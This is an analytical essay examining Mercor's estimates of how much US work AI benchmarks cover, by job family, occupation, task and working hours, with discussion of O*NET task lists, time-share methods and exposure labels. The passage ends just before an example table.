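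These numbers, like the first set, are invented, and real benchmarks fall between the two extremes. RedlineBench, with its three negotiations, is probably close to the second extreme. If a judge mistook contract editing for part of a purchasing manager's job, a benchmark like that could by itself put the job task far above five.

Requiring the five prompts to come from at least two benchmarks would help, because prompts by different designers are less likely to mislead the judge in the same way. But it would also exclude job tasks that only one benchmark tests, even if it tests them thoroughly. Having people check the matches behind the covered job tasks would be more direct. Five prompts for each of the 924 tasks would make 4,620 pairs, which Mercor's network of experts could manage.

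## How much is covered by job family, occupation and task

Benchmarks cover a smaller share of American work when it is counted in smaller units. Mercor finds at least one covered occupation in 16 of the 22 job families (73%). Only 208 of the 923 occupations (23%) have a covered task, and only 924 of the 18,797 tasks (5%) are covered.

All three figures come from the same matches between prompts and job tasks. They differ because an occupation counts as covered if one of its job tasks is covered, and so does a whole family of about 850 job tasks. Covering one job task in each of 16 families would produce the 73%, although those 16 would be less than 0.1% of all job tasks. The family figure is also the easiest to distort, since one job task wrongly counted as covered can add a whole family.

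### Coverage in each job family

The table gives Mercor's counts for twelve families, with percentages added. The figures for the other ten families follow by subtraction from the totals.

| Job family | Occupations covered | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and Math | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Community Service | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Legal | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and Financial | 33 of 48 | 69% |
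| Office and Admin | 21 of 51 | 41% |
| Management | 21 of 56 | 38% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 19 of 56 | 34% |
| Arts and Media | 13 of 40 | 33% |
| Sales | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Science | 15 of 60 | 25% |
| Education and Library | 9 of 62 | 15% |
| Healthcare Practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |
| Other ten families | 15 of 382 | 4% |
| All families | 208 of 923 | 23% |

The twelve named families contain 193 of the 208 covered occupations. The other ten families contain 382 occupations, of which 15 are covered. Six of those ten families have no covered occupations, so all 15 are in the remaining four.

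In the government's standard classification, the ten families are healthcare support, protective services, food preparation, cleaning and grounds maintenance, personal care, farming, construction, repair, production and transport. Much of their work is physical. *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers* (2026) sorts the 169 tasks that O*NET lists for seven construction occupations and finds that 137 involve physical movement. Benchmarks that tested only the other 32 would miss 81% of the tasks.

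The percentages also depend on how finely the government divides each line of work. O*NET has a single occupation for lawyers, whether they handle mergers or divorces, but separate ones for cardiologists, dermatologists and many other medical specialists. Five prompts about merger contracts can therefore make "Lawyers" a covered occupation, which adds 14 percentage points to the Legal family. Five prompts about primary care may cover family doctors, but that adds only about one point to Healthcare Practitioners and leaves cardiologists uncovered. Education is also finely divided, because O*NET lists university teachers separately by subject. The gap between 71% for Legal and 13% for Healthcare Practitioners probably exaggerates how much better benchmarks test law than medicine.

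The Legal family also leaves out legal secretaries and court clerks, whom the government classifies as office and administrative workers. Mercor reports that its benchmarks cover hardly any of their job tasks. Adding these two occupations would bring the share of Legal occupations with at least one covered job task to 5 of 9 if neither has one, or 7 of 9 if both do.

### What a covered occupation amounts to

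Community Service, which includes social workers, counselors and clergy, has a surprisingly high share, though few benchmarks test counseling. The reason may be that social workers also keep case records and write reports, which a model can do on a computer. If five prompts match a task of that kind, the occupation counts as covered even if nobody has tested the counseling. This is only a guess about Community Service, but under this rule it could happen in any job family.

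The number of covered job tasks is by itself a poor guide to how many occupations are covered. Mercor counts 924 covered job tasks and, by coincidence, 923 occupations. If benchmark designers had spread the covered tasks evenly, every occupation would count as covered, but with only about one task each. If they had concentrated on complete jobs, the same 924 tasks would make up the full task lists of only about 45 average occupations, or 5%, and the rest would have no coverage.

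The actual figure of 208 lies between these extremes. Benchmarks cover about one occupation in five, and just over a fifth of the job tasks within those occupations, an average of 4.4 each. That is why they cover only about 5% of all job tasks.

A stricter rule would considerably reduce the number of covered occupations. Suppose an occupation needed ten covered tasks, about half of an average list, to count as covered. The 208 occupations have 924 covered tasks between them and at least one each, so at most 79 could have ten or more. That is less than 9% of all occupations, and the true number is probably well below 79, because reaching it would require nearly all of the other 129 to have only one covered task.

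The one covered job task doesn't have to be important either. O*NET labels each job task "Core" or "Supplemental" in its *Task Statements* file. Mercor's rule counts prompts without regard to this label, so a supplemental job task can be enough to make an occupation covered. Mercor could easily publish a second count that requires a core job task, since the labels are already in the database.

### Comparison with a study of 43 benchmarks

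Wang and colleagues, whose tagging method Mercor adapted, report that their 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains and 85.4% of skills. The 56.5% almost certainly refers to job families rather than job tasks, so the gap between it and Mercor's 5% does not mean that the two studies disagree sharply.

Wang and colleagues define coverage as the share of unique paths through their taxonomy that at least one item matches. For work domains, each path ends in a job task, but the published percentages are multiples of 1/23, or one job family out of 23, so 56.5% would be 13 families.

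The Remote Labor Index also suggests that domain coverage is a share of the 23 job families. It contributed just nine items, yet its domain coverage is 21.7%. To cover that share of the taxonomy's 5,806 job tasks, each item would have had to match about 140 tasks on average, and to cover that share of the 743 occupations, about 18 occupations. It is far more believable that the nine items matched five of the 23 families. Wang and colleagues don't explain this way of counting, so 13 of 23 remains an inference, though a fairly safe one.

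The skill taxonomy has 41 narrow skills, so 85.4% coverage means 35 of them. Three benchmarks have skill percentages that are multiples of 1/9 instead, probably because the calculation used the taxonomy's nine mid-level categories. High coverage is easier to reach with skills because there are few of them and they recur in many jobs. For example, a prompt about almost any office job requires getting information.

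Wang and colleagues' 13 of 23 families should therefore be compared with Mercor's 16 of 22. The extra family is probably the military. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of how useful generative AI is in different occupations, leaves out military jobs because O*NET has no task data for them. Without that family, Wang and colleagues' result would be 13 of 22, or 59%, compared with Mercor's 73%.

Mercor's figure is surprisingly the higher one. Mercor used fewer benchmarks and required five prompts for the same job task, while Wang and colleagues accepted a single item anywhere in a family and included two benchmarks of physical work. Mercor's figure may be higher because it chose benchmarks for economic breadth and tagged every prompt, whereas Wang and colleagues tagged a sample, or because Mercor's judge attaches tags more freely. Running both procedures on the same prompts would help separate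 these explanations, which have very different implications for the map.

GDPval covers 11 job families by itself. If the total of 13 covered families is right, the other 42 benchmarks together add only two.

### Where the test items are concentrated

Coverage figures show whether anyone has tested a category, but not how testing is distributed across categories. Wang and colleagues also counted the items in each domain. They describe benchmark effort as "overwhelmingly concentrated" in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for only 7.6% of US employment.

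Other office work gets very little coverage. Of the 19,179 examples counted, 1.4% (about 270) concern management, 0.7% (about 130) architecture and engineering, and 0.3% (about 60) law. The total exceeds the 10,288 items sampled, probably because an item that matches two domains counts in both.

Physical work doesn't fully explain the lack of tests. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label job tasks as digital or physical, and estimate that 88% of management work is digital, as is 71% of architecture and engineering and 70% of legal work. The model had to choose one label for each task, which is crude for something like inspecting a building and writing up the results. Still, the errors would have to be very large for management work to be mostly physical.

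They find a similar imbalance among skills. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the skill is to it. They test interacting with other people very little, although most jobs involve it. A single item is enough to count a skill as covered, even one that many jobs depend on, so skill coverage can be high while testing is very uneven.

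The exact shares depend partly on how Wang and colleagues sampled the items. ColBench, a software benchmark, makes up 28% of all items (20,020 of 72,342) but 8% of the sample (860 of 10,288). WorkArena, which tests office work in a web browser, has 16,833 items, of which they sampled 300. Counting every item would change the percentages and could raise or lower the software share. It probably wouldn't make law or management prominent, because none of the 43 benchmarks is devoted to either.

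### Why most legal occupations still count as covered

Legal work accounts for 0.3% of the examples in one study, but 71% of legal occupations are covered in the other. These results are compatible because a small share of a large collection can still meet a low threshold. Covering five legal occupations takes at most 25 well-placed prompts, five for one job task in each occupation. Related occupations often have overlapping job tasks, such as legal research for lawyers, paralegals and judges' clerks, so five prompts could be enough if each matched a job task in all five occupations. In principle, the 60 or so legal examples that Wang and colleagues found would be more than enough.

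Mercor's list also contains many more legal tasks. According to Vidgen and colleagues, APEX-Agents alone has 160 prompts for corporate lawyers, more than twice the number of legal examples in the 43 benchmarks. APEX-1 adds more, and Harvey LAB adds another 1,749 if it is on the list.

Those additional prompts might not cover many more job tasks. All three benchmarks include the document drafting and review that corporate law associates do, so new prompts will often match job tasks that already have five prompts. A high share of occupations in the Legal family could therefore be covered even though many of their job tasks, such as presenting evidence in court, are not.

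### How the list of job tasks affects the result

The 5% figure represents 924 of 18,797 job tasks, and the choice of O*NET edition changes it little. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) gives the same total for version 30.2, released in 2025, and *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) gives 18,796 for version 29.2. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) extracted 20,024 entries from the 2018 edition. Dividing by that total instead would lower coverage from 4.9% to 4.6%.

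The kind of work on the list matters far more. There is little reason to include roofing or nursing care when measuring how well benchmarks cover work that an AI agent could do on a computer. Wang and colleagues identified 5,806 job tasks that involve computer use. *Future of Work with AI Agents* narrowed the list further. It used GPT-4o to select occupations that rely mainly on computers and job tasks that a person can finish on one, and kept only the job tasks that workers do more than monthly. That left 2,131 job tasks in 287 occupations.

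The table shows how much the coverage percentage could change depending on which task list is used. It assumes that all 924 covered job tasks appear on the shorter lists. Some probably don't, which would make the true percentages for those lists lower.

| List of job tasks | Length | Coverage if it includes all 924 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor's list | 18,797 | 4.9% |
| Job tasks with an importance rating | 17,951 | 5.1% |
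| Job tasks that involve computer use | 5,806 | 15.9% |
| Frequent computer tasks in computer-based jobs | 2,131 | 43.4% |

The last two rows show that much of the 95% of job tasks without coverage is work that computer-based benchmarks could never test. This doesn't mean Mercor's figure is wrong, since its map is meant to describe the whole economy. But at least 84% of job tasks that involve computers also lack adequate coverage by Mercor's definition, which is harder to explain by the limits of software.

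Mercor could also improve the count by weighting each job task by its importance rating, so that supervising legal assistants no longer counted as much as drafting legal documents. *Who Delegates to AI?* describes these ratings as scores on a five-point scale, averaged over the people who answered O*NET's survey. Ratings are missing for 846 job tasks, including every task listed for 26 occupations, so Mercor would have to exclude these tasks or estimate their ratings.

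### Work that O*NET leaves out

A list of job tasks can also be too short. The Stanford study that found 79 job tasks missing from O*NET is by Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026), in *TaskNet*, which first appeared as a working paper on October 26 and then through the National Bureau of Economic Research on November 9. (Its lead author, Jennifer Wang, is not the Wang whose tagging method Mercor adapted.)

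The interviews produced 2,726 reports of everyday work, and the researchers used software to combine them into 202 statements. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202, though Nordqvist points out that this doesn't mean they have entered the public database. Another 318 workers then rated how relevant and important the statements were. Of the statements, 79 were new and 58 refined an existing description in O*NET.

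O*NET has 118 job tasks for these six occupations, so 79 additions would make the list 67% longer. If every occupation's list grew by the same proportion, the total would rise from 18,797 to about 31,400 job tasks. Coverage would fall from 4.9% to 2.9% if benchmarks tested none of the new job tasks, and would not change if they tested the new ones as often as the old. Six occupations are too few to extrapolate to 923, so these figures only indicate how sensitive the percentage is to added job tasks.

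The count of missing statements also makes the gap look larger than it is. Wang, Haupt and colleagues checked both lists against reports from workers whose interviews were not used to build TaskNet. O*NET covered 79% of the tasks these workers reported, and TaskNet covered 89%. Since O*NET would need 67% more entries to gain those ten percentage points, the missing entries probably include many narrow or uncommon activities and some that differ from existing entries only in detail. The difference was smaller in employers' job postings, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the listed activities and O*NET matched 70.2%, according to EconoTimes.

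Neither list is complete. TaskNet lacks 11% of what the additional workers reported, and a quarter of O*NET's job tasks have no match in it. Some of those tasks may be obsolete, but others may be duties that the interviewed workers didn't have or didn't think to mention. An average of 22 interviews per occupation is not many for a job like software development, which varies widely between employers.

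Some of the work missing from O*NET involves AI. EconoTimes notes that Mercor's post about the study attributed five new or altered tasks to the use of AI. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Until O*NET has a suitable task statement for such work, the map cannot properly count benchmarks that test it. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes a separate task list for tracking the automation of AI research.

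Mercor is also trying to replace the list its map relies on. Its job advertisement *Software Developer*, for a study of that occupation, offers experienced developers $64 an hour to help build "a new, more accurate version of O*NET". A revised list could change the map's percentages even if the benchmarks stayed the same. For example, splitting one covered job task into three would divide its prompts among them and could leave all three below the threshold of five prompts. Readers could tell changes in testing from changes in how work is described only if Mercor published results for both the old and new lists.

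## What share of working hours the covered tasks take up

A count of job tasks ignores how long each one takes, so to estimate coverage in hours, Mercor had to know how people in each occupation divide their time. The categories in the government's American Time Use Survey are too broad for this. Mercor instead used time shares from *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which cover nearly every job task in O*NET. A time share is the estimated fraction of a worker's hours spent on one job task.

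To get from time shares to a national figure, one adds up the time shares of the covered job tasks in each occupation, multiplies the sum by the number of people in that occupation, adds the results for all occupations and divides by total employment:

covered share of hours = Σₒ (Eₒ × Σₜ sₜₒ) ÷ Σₒ Eₒ

Eₒ is employment in occupation o, and sₜₒ is the share of working time its workers spend on job task t. The inner sum includes only covered job tasks. Suppose an economy has 800 cleaners who spend 5% of their time on covered job tasks and 200 analysts who spend 50%. The covered share is (40 + 100) ÷ 1,000, or 14%, which is much closer to the cleaners' figure than to the analysts'.

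Mercor states that it combined its coverage estimates with these time shares, but the employment weights in this formula are a reconstruction. They are the natural reading because a share of all American working hours has to give large occupations more weight than small ones. Mercor also says that it used employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and assumed a 40-hour week, but for a different calculation, the total pay of each occupation.

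If Mercor assumed 40 hours here too, the hours cancel out and only the number of workers matters. Occupations with many part-time workers would then get too much weight. Restaurant work is often part-time and has little or no coverage, so this assumption would make the covered share slightly too low.

Employment figures also need adjusting to match O*NET. The Bureau counts workers by six-digit occupation code, but O*NET divides some of these codes into narrower occupations. Web administrators and information security engineers, for example, share code 15-1299, so anyone applying the formula has to decide how many of that code's workers to assign to each.

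### How often people do a task, and how long it takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues break down the time a worker spends on a job task into how many times a day the worker does it and how long it takes each time. For example, a lawyer who attends two half-hour meetings a day spends an hour a day in meetings.

The frequencies come from O*NET's surveys of workers, who choose one of seven answers from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues convert the three most frequent answers into 7, 2 and 1 times a day. For less frequent tasks, they use data on the hours and weeks people work in each occupation, or assume 40 hours a week and 52 weeks a year if there are no data. They then average over everyone who answered, counting workers who never do the task as zero.

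O*NET has no data on how long tasks take, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a language model. They tried asking it for the duration of each task, but the answers often implied more hours than people actually work. They therefore asked GPT-5.2 an easier question for every pair of tasks in an occupation, namely which one takes longer to do once. It could also answer that the two take about the same time or that it couldn't tell.

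The model had to ignore how often people do each task and assume that the worker has no generative AI. The instructions also defined doing a task "once". For cleaning a home, it means cleaning one home one time. For something like writing a book, it means the time a typical worker spends to make meaningful progress in a day.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded undecided answers and those the model gave a probability below 70%. They combined the rest into a ranking with Copeland's method, a voting rule that orders candidates by their results in head-to-head contests. The ranking cost $250 in total for 876 occupations.

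### Fitting the durations to a seven-hour day

A ranking gives the order of the durations but not their length. To get hours, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best set of numbers that satisfies a list of constraints. Its main constraints are:

- The time spent on all of an occupation's job tasks must add up to seven hours a day.
- A task that ranks higher must take longer than the next one down, by at least a fixed margin.
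- No task can take less than zero hours.

They chose seven hours rather than eight to leave room for breaks and for work that O*NET doesn't list.

Take an invented occupation with three job tasks. Workers answer customers' questions 7 times a day, prepare a report once a day and carry out an inspection 0.2 times a day, or once in a five-day week. The model ranks the inspection as longest and the questions as shortest. Durations of 0.25, 3.25 and 10 hours fit both the ranking and the working day:

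(7 × 0.25) + (1 × 3.25) + (0.2 × 10) = 1.75 + 3.25 + 2 = 7 hours

If benchmarks cover only the report, they cover one of three job tasks, or 33%, but 46% of working time, because the report takes 3.25 of the seven hours.

Other durations fit equally well. If the tasks took 0.5, 2 and 7.5 hours, the day would still add up to seven hours and the ranking would be the same, but the report would take only 29% of the time. To choose among such solutions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the linear program pick the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest durations, because they expect this gap to be large in most occupations.

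The table shows how much the choice matters when an occupation has only three job tasks.

| Rule for durations | Questions | Report | Inspection | Report's share of the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 0.25 h | 3.25 h | 10 h | 46% |
| Another solution that fits | 0.5 h | 2 h | 7.5 h | 29% |
| Largest gap, with a margin of 3 hours | 0 h | 3 h | 20 h | 43% |
| Largest gap, with a margin of 1 hour | 0 h | 1 h | 30 h | 14% |
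| Every task takes equally long | 0.85 h | 0.85 h | 0.85 h | 12% |

The constraints allow a weekly inspection to take 30 hours, which is absurd. Real occupations have about 20 job tasks, which leaves much less freedom because each task has to exceed the one below it by the margin, and those differences take up most of the day.

For 64% of occupations, the full ranking would not fit into seven hours, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped ranking constraints, starting with the shortest task, until it did. The results for these occupations therefore ignore part of the model's ranking of short tasks. Dropping only enough constraints to make the ranking fit also leaves few solutions to choose from, so the choice of rule matters less than in the example.

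Another drawback of the largest-gap rule is that the program, as published, gives the shortest task no time, which produces the zeros in the table. This happens because moving time from the shortest task to the longest always widens the gap. The error is small if the shortest task is signing a form once a month, but large if it is answering the phone all day. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried spreading time as evenly as the constraints allow, and their results on AI exposure changed little. They did not run this check on benchmark coverage, which depends on a much smaller set of job tasks.

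### Comparing the ranking with workers' own

To check the ranking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited people who work full-time in five occupations. After excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, they had 52 of the 86 participants left, 10 or 11 per occupation. The workers compared pairs of job tasks, much as the model had, and could correct the resulting ranking.

The table gives the agreement as Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

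| Occupation | Workers | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human resources managers | 10 | 0.66 | 83% |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 10 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Lawyers | 10 | 0.58 | 79% |
| Software developers | 11 | 0.57 | 79% |
| Customer service representatives | 11 | 0.50 | 75% |

The result for customer service representatives narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Overall, though, the method agrees with the workers' combined ranking about as well as the average worker does. The comparison favors the workers, because the combined ranking includes each worker's own answers but not the model's.

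This is decent evidence that a language model can tell which of two office tasks takes longer. It is weaker evidence for the time shares, because nobody asked these workers how many hours they spend on any task. The same ranking can fit very different divisions of the day, as the three-task example shows. All five occupations involve mostly desk work. Benchmarks cover some of that work, so these jobs are a sensible place to check the covered hours, but the study has no such check for nurses, drivers or cooks.

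To test how tightly the constraints determine the answer, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues searched for the solution that differed most from their own while still satisfying the constraints. The difference averaged 1.5 hours in a seven-hour day, and the worst case was about 6 hours. These figures measure distance across the whole list of tasks, so moving about an hour and four minutes from one task to another would produce the average difference. They describe the range of solutions as small when presenting this test but as "non-negligible" when discussing limitations, and the second description seems fairer for individual job tasks.

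A comparison with earlier estimates gives a similar result. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) asked a language model what share of their time workers spend on each task. Across 16,510 job tasks, the two sets of estimates have a rank correlation of 0.55, and one explains about 24% of the variation in the other. Even this agreement is not fully independent, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose their 70% cutoff partly by how well the results matched the earlier estimates.

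### Errors in the frequencies

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly assume O*NET's frequencies are correct. They spot-checked a few, including two for dental hygienists that look reasonable: cleaning deposits from teeth 6.01 times a day and running community health clinics 0.001 times a day.

The survey's top answer, "hourly or more", is counted as 7 times a day however often the worker does the task. A customer service representative who takes 60 five-minute calls spends five hours on the phone, but 7 calls of that length would take only 35 minutes. The linear program could compensate by lengthening the calls, but the ranking prevents it from making them longer than the tasks ranked above them. The method therefore probably underestimates work made up of many short, repeated actions. If benchmarks cover such work, as tests of customer service might, Mercor's estimate of covered hours will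 be too low.

Multiplying a task's average frequency by its average duration can also misstate the time spent on it, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose one worker handles 10 claims a day at 6 minutes each and another handles 2 at 30 minutes each. Both spend an hour a day on claims, but multiplying their averages, 6 claims and 18 minutes, gives 1.8 hours. The method overestimates a task's time whenever faster workers do it more often, and the data to correct this don't exist for all of O*NET.

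The method also assigns the whole seven-hour day to tasks on O*NET's list. EconoTimes reported that the list covered 79% of the tasks workers described in the Stanford interviews. If the missing 21% took up a proportional amount of time and no benchmark tested any of it, the covered share of hours would fall from 10% to about 8%. The method leaves one hour of the working day unassigned, but this doesn't account for the missing tasks, because time shares are calculated from the remaining seven hours.

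The number of occupations also differs. Mercor's map has 923, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated time shares only for the 876 with all the necessary data. Mercor must either leave out the other 47 or fill in their time shares another way. This is unlikely to change the national figure much unless some of the 47 employ a great many people.

Asking workers how many hours they spend on each task would avoid several of these problems. Mercor could add this question to the surveys for its own version of O*NET, such as the half-hour one that its *Lawyer — O*NET Occupation Study* advertises. The answers would allow a much better test of the time shares than a ranking does.

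### How much the weighting matters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed their time shares to study AI exposure, an estimate of whether a language model could greatly cut the time a job task takes. Benchmark coverage is a different measure but uses the same arithmetic. For both, researchers label some of a job's tasks and calculate how much of the job those tasks make up.

For massage therapists, 44% of job tasks are exposed under a common weighting that counts O*NET's supplemental tasks half as much as its core ones. The exposed tasks include drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients to other therapists. They take only 16% of a massage therapist's time, because most of the day goes to massage. The drop is proportionally larger for forest and conservation workers, from 29% of tasks to about 4% of time. Their exposed tasks are minor duties such as keeping tallies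 of trees, and most of their time goes to work like felling trees and driving bulldozers.

For actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, weighting by time has the opposite effect. Only 37% of their job tasks are exposed, but these take 89% of their time. The remaining tasks include negotiating terms, explaining changes to customers and testifying before public agencies. Actuaries spend much less time on these than on analyzing statistics and calculating premiums.

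Across the economy, weighting tasks by time lowers measured exposure in most occupations but raises it in the most exposed ones. It also replaces 11 of the occupations on the list of the 25 most exposed, and nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how little time it takes to update a record or answer a question. The cap of 7 times a day may also explain part of it.

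Another method could give quite different results. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, also start from O*NET's frequencies but assume that every job task in an occupation takes equally long. In the three-task example, this gives the questions 85% of the day, the report 12% and the inspection 2%. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their assumption may underweight rare tasks that take a long time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that ranking tasks by frequency alone produces an order with little relation to their own ranking.

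Both methods show that work is unevenly divided among a job's tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the top three tasks take about 31% of a worker's effort. The median occupation in their data has 19 tasks, so three tasks would take about 16% if all took equal effort. A few covered tasks can therefore make up a good part of a job or almost none of it, depending on how central they are.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) argues that anyone who publishes an exposure index should also report its results under alternative choices. Mercor could do this for the map by calculating covered hours with equal weights, with frequencies alone and with the time shares it uses now. Readers could then see whether the covered share stays near 10%.

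### How 5% of job tasks can take 10% of hours

The 924 covered job tasks make up about 5% of all job tasks but take about 10% of working hours, or about four hours of an average 40-hour week. The average covered task therefore takes about twice as many hours nationally as the average job task.

This could be because workers spend more of their day on covered tasks, because the occupations with covered tasks employ more people, or both. The national figure doesn't show which. But all covered hours are in the 208 occupations with at least one covered job task, so these occupations' share of national hours, multiplied by the average share of the day their workers spend on covered tasks, must be about 10%.

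If the 208 occupations account for 23% of working hours, the same as their share of all occupations, then covered tasks take up about 43% of the hours worked in them. That would mean benchmarks test tasks that take up more time than average, in occupations of ordinary size. If the 208 occupations account for 45% of working hours, covered tasks take up about 22% of the hours worked in them, which is roughly the share of those occupations' listed tasks that are covered. In that case, benchmarks test tasks that take an ordinary amount of time, in large occupations. Mercor could show which case is closer to the truth by publishing how many people work in the 208 occupations.

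The 10% is only a rough measure of how much work has been tested. It includes every hour that lawyers spend drafting documents, even if the matching prompts involve only contracts, and it excludes some job tasks that have a few matching prompts.

The 10% estimate relies on so many approximations that it could easily be wrong by several percentage points. Mercor's conclusion that most working hours lack coverage is much more secure. If the true share were twice the estimate, 80% of hours would still have little or no coverage, and only a share five times the estimate would reach half. Errors in the time shares alone are unlikely to make that much difference, because they only redistribute hours within each occupation. The choice of 29 benchmarks could shift the estimate further.

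### How much of the other 90% is physical work

Studies of remote work give a rough idea of how many of the uncovered hours go to physical work, such as cooking, lifting patients or repairing roofs. Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET and government employment data in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* to estimate that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary.

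Suppose that remote-capable jobs account for 37% of working hours and include all the covered hours. Coverage of these jobs would then be 10 ÷ 37, or about 27%. This is an upper limit, because any covered hours in other jobs, such as the time a nurse spends on patient records, would reduce it. If 2 of the 10 percentage points were in jobs that people can't do from home, coverage of remote-capable jobs would be about 22%.

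At least 73% of the hours in remote-capable jobs have little or no coverage. These hours account for 27 of the 90 percentage points of US working hours with little or no coverage, which leaves at most 63 for jobs that people cannot do entirely from home. By this estimate, those jobs account for no more than 70% of the poorly covered hours (63 ÷ 90), and some of those hours also involve a computer.

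The table shows how the limit would change if remote-capable jobs made up a different share of hours, or if a longer list of benchmarks raised the covered share to 15%.

| Remote-capable jobs' share of hours | Highest possible coverage if 10% of all hours are covered | Highest possible coverage if 15% are covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 33% | 50% |
| 37% | 27% | 41% |
| 45% | 22% | 33% |

The 45% row may be more accurate than the 37% row if people in remote-capable jobs work longer hours than others, which is likely because many restaurant and shop jobs are part-time. The 45% row is also relevant to readers interested in remote-capable work rather than remote-capable jobs. Dingel and Neiman count only jobs that people can do entirely from home, so their 37% excludes paperwork done by doctors and construction managers. Including such work would raise the total and lower the highest possible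 coverage.

Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that about 45% of labor input goes to tasks that are not exposed to language models, even with additional software. These tasks are disproportionately manual or interpersonal. If all the covered hours were in the other 55%, benchmarks would cover at most 18% of it. This comparison is rough because it combines time shares from two different methods, but it also suggests that benchmarks leave most of the work AI might help with uncovered.

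Some work that people can do from home is hard to test. A therapist can see patients by video and a sales manager can coach her team by phone, but a benchmark designer would have to simulate the patient or the team. Some of the 73% is therefore missing because of this difficulty. The rest includes a lot of ordinary desk work, such as legal secretaries' tasks, which a designer could test with little more than a set of files and a clear assignment.

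## Which kinds of work are tested most, and why

Mercor's second main finding is that benchmark coverage is higher for job tasks with high AI exposure and in occupations with large wage bills (employment times average wage). For example, benchmarks cover many of lawyers' job tasks but hardly any of those of legal secretaries or court clerks, although a language model could speed up plenty of the work in all three occupations. Mercor takes this pattern as a sign that "the AI community is focusing on the largest labor markets first", while smaller, middle-income office occupations get too little testing.

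### What AI exposure measures

Mercor took its exposure labels from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which labeled each job task by whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without making the result worse. Quality counts as unchanged if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped.

| Label | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
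| E0 | A language model saves little or no time, or lowers the quality |
| E1 | A chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half |
| E2 | A chatbot alone could not, but additional software built on a language model could |

Eloundou and colleagues gave tasks that need image tools a separate label, E3, but merged it into E2 for their analysis. Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 applied the labels separately. The humans put 15% of job tasks in E1 and 47% in E1 or E2, while GPT-4 put 14% in E1 and 56% in E1 or E2.

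Mercor reduces these labels to two groups, high and low exposure. "High" could mean E1 alone or E1 and E2 together, and the wider definition is much more dependable. For E1 and E2 together, GPT-4 and the humans agreed on 82.1% of tasks, when chance would give about 50%. For E1 alone, they agreed on 80.8%, but two raters who each applied the label at random to about 15% of tasks would agree about 75% of the time. The wider definition also suits the map better, because an agentic benchmark gives the model files and tools, which is closer to the additional software of E2 than to a chatbot alone.

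Exposure is a judgement about potential, and Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks where a model would help a worker from those where it would replace one. Their raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they judged. According to a review of methods from O*NET, measures built only on tasks may also overstate AI's effect on whole occupations, because they ignore factors such as how well people adapt to change.

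The labels also date from 2023, and later researchers have revised the method. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) object that a rater who assigns a label in one go does not have to explain where the time savings come from. They had a language model play a worker who breaks a job task into steps, estimates how long each step takes now, and estimates how much of that time a chatbot would save. They ran this three times per task and kept the median.

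One example is a restaurant host who takes reservations. A rubric similar to the one from 2023 implies savings of 80–100%, but the simulated worker estimated at most 25%, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's booking system or telephone can do little more than write messages.

Wan and colleagues found that 46.6% of 857 occupations have at least half of their tasks exposed, compared with 68.7% under the rubric. Both figures use a time-saving threshold of 25%, lower than the 50% Eloundou and colleagues used. The rubric is an update of the 2023 one, and the two agree fairly closely (R² = 0.76), so the older labels may be too generous, at least for chatbots.

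Wan and colleagues simulated workers who use a chatbot, whereas the map's benchmarks mostly test agents that can open files and operate software. An agent with access to the booking system could save the host far more time than a chatbot could. The newer estimates are more transparent than the 2023 labels, but they would not clearly be better for Mercor's purpose until someone repeats the simulation with agents.

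### The regression behind the finding

To relate coverage to exposure and wage bills, Mercor fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. Each observation is a job task, and the outcome is whether the task is covered. In its simplest form, the model is:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × H + c × ln(W)

Here p is the probability that the job task is covered, so p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of coverage. H is 1 for high exposure and 0 for low, and W is the occupation's wage bill. If b is positive, high-exposure tasks have higher odds of coverage than low-exposure tasks in occupations with the same wage bill. If c is positive, the odds rise with the wage bill.

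Mercor charts the estimated probability that benchmarks cover a job task, with one series for high exposure and one for low. The horizontal axis shows the annual wage bill on a logarithmic scale from $500 million to $50 billion. The vertical axis runs from 0% to 20%, so even the tasks most likely to be covered, which are exposed tasks in very large occupations, have no more than about a one-in-five chance.

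The next table uses invented coefficients to show how such a chart works. In this example, high exposure triples the odds of coverage, and c is 0.4, so doubling the wage bill raises the odds by about 32%.

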